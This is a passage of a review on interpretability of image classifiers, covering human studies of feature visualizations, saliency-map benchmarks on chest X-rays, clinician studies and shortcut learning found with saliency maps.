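### Feature visualizations and photographs

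*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared feature visualizations with strongly activating photographs in two experiments, with 10 and 23 people. Participants saw reference pictures for one channel of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs activates that channel more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

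In one experiment, 10 people were right 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference pictures, they were right close to 50% of the time. In the other experiment, people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people.

Those results came from showing people several reference pictures at once, but each cell of an activation atlas has only one. With a single reference picture, accuracy was 65% when it was a visualization and 73% when it was a photograph. These pictures represented single channels rather than the averaged vectors in an atlas, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well people would read an atlas. They are still another reason to look at the photograph patches as well as the visualizations.

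This task may unfairly favour photographs, because a participant can answer correctly by matching something that only appears alongside what the channel detects. Olah and colleagues had argued that visualizations help people tell the two apart.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument with 323 online workers. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

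Participants without reference pictures were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that the unit responds to the main object. Accuracy was about 67% with visualizations and 66% to 67% with photographs or combinations of the two. Visualizations therefore helped people predict what would change a unit's activation, but only slightly, and no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did not find visualizations clearly better either.

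*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is a larger study that again asked participants to choose between two new photographs. More than 1,900 online workers did this for 767 units from nine networks, including transformers and networks trained on 400 million images. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Visualizations helped less in every network for which the researchers made them. Adversarial training made ResNet-50's visualizations more useful, but photographs were still better. The newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1.

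Participants had an easy version of the task, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of a unit's activations. For two networks, the researchers also used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy then dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell almost to 50% when they were visualizations. Both kinds of reference show what activates a unit most strongly, which appears to be a poor guide to its more ordinary responses. The finding agrees with the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues.

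### Locating disease in an X-ray

Clinical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a disease is, although the maps were designed to explain predictions. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Their networks had learned to recognize ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from X-rays that had labels but no outlines. Two radiologists drew the correct outlines, and three others drew outlines for comparison. The researchers measured the overlap between a map and the correct outline as a fraction of the total area the two covered. As a more lenient test, they checked whether the map's brightest point fell inside the outline.

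Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the correct outlines was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point was inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. It did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

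A network could classify a finding accurately and still produce a poor map of it. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network scored 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is probably part of the reason. Saporta and colleagues found the largest gaps between maps and radiologists for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

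Locating a disease is a different task from explaining a prediction. If a network recognizes a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map would mark the tube instead of the lung and score poorly on location. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a poor result. This may not matter to a doctor who only wants to find the lesion, but an engineer checking the network needs to know.

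In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) show that a score for how well a saliency map locates disease may reveal little about the network. They tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia. Their score combines how much of the area highlighted by the map is diseased with how much of the diseased area the map highlights. A perfect map would score 1.

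| What produced the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Best saliency method | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Average of all earlier outlines | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Arun and colleagues made the average by combining the radiologists' outlines from the training and validation X-rays into one picture, which they used for every patient. It contained no information about the individual patient or the network, but for pneumonia it beat all eight saliency methods except XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. The researchers recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a network to do so.

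They also trained the same kind of classifier twice and compared the two networks' maps for the same X-rays using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. For collapsed lungs, the similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, while two networks trained to outline the disease had a similarity of 0.98. For pneumonia, the saliency methods' scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 for two networks trained to locate the disease. A hospital that retrained its classifier could therefore see quite different maps for the same patient.

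This doesn't show that the maps are wrong, because two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. The comparison with networks trained to locate disease is also uneven, since those networks learned from outlines that gave them a single right answer. XRAI gave the most repeatable maps, but they failed the researchers' test because they changed too little when the network's weights were randomized.

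Guided backpropagation passed that test, although it had failed the one by Adebayo and colleagues. Arun and colleagues required the map from a random network to differ from the original map at least as much as two patients' maps differ from each other. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this requirement may have been easy to meet.

### Whether maps help clinicians

A map that locates a lesion imperfectly could still help a doctor make a diagnosis, so the most relevant studies measure doctors' accuracy, but there are few good ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of research on explanations for clinicians, rated only eight of 51 studies at low risk of bias.

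In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a network's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad maps as well. The predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, a gain of about 7 readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant. The order probably favoured the maps, because the surgeons saw them last, when they already knew the scans. The maps may still have a small benefit, but nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions.

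Clinicians' opinions of the maps are more favourable. In another of the eight studies, 97 surveyed clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust, but the study did not test whether the maps improved their decisions. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although its maps may reveal little about the network.

Saliency maps may also be less helpful than other kinds of explanation. A third study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change for the network to give a different answer. The counterfactual images led to better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to doctors.

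Explanations would be especially valuable if they helped doctors notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the models they consulted were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some predictions came with image-based explanations, which for biased models marked parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

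Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations visibly marked irrelevant areas, but most clinicians evidently did not act on this warning. Similarly, in the studies of planted signals, people who saw suspicious maps often failed to reject the network.

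The same concern now applies to language models that read medical images. *An Exploratory Study*, which tested such models on urological images, cites the clinicians' loss of accuracy and notes that language models also use irrelevant features of images. It recommends testing a model on the patients it is meant for, checking its results for particular groups and monitoring it after deployment, none of which requires explaining individual predictions.

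### Shortcuts found in real datasets

Researchers have also used saliency maps to find faults that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine an image classifier that recognized horses well. In many photographs, the resulting maps highlighted a source tag in the corner instead of the horse. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection.

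The researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, and the classifier no longer classified the photograph as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it classified the car as a horse. These edits showed that the classifier used the tag, regardless of how reliable the maps are in general. The classifier was of an older type than the deep networks discussed so far, but the same check works for both.

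Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program to group similar maps, so that a person could inspect a few from each group instead of thousands. This makes it easier to find a shortcut that affects a small share of the images, provided the person recognizes the pattern as suspicious.

*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) shows that networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays use shortcuts. The X-rays with and without COVID-19 came largely from different sources, so a network could learn to recognize the source instead of the disease. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that label the patient's left or right side.

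Several other checks supported this reading. The networks were much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals, and swapping the letters between X-rays changed the networks' outputs. The researchers also trained an image generator to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into ones that looked positive, and it altered the letters as well as the lungs. The drop in accuracy alone would have shown that the networks had a problem, but not its cause. The researchers used the maps to find a possible cause and the edited images to test it.

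Both discoveries involved marks with a clear location, which a map can highlight and a person can recognize as irrelevant. They show that saliency maps can lead people to a real fault, but not how often this happens, because unsuccessful searches are less likely to be published. *Mask of Truth* notes that methods for detecting shortcuts in medical images often look for a single kind of bias and depend on someone already knowing about it.

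Developers sometimes use maps without the further checks. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues for the point that testing on outside data isn't enough, and uses gradient maps to examine a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from CT scans. In its examples, the system seemed to respond to hazy patches and nodules in the lungs but not to fluid around the lungs. This is plausible, but such results can reassure people wrongly. Painting out the hazy patches and running the system again would test more directly whether it depends on them.
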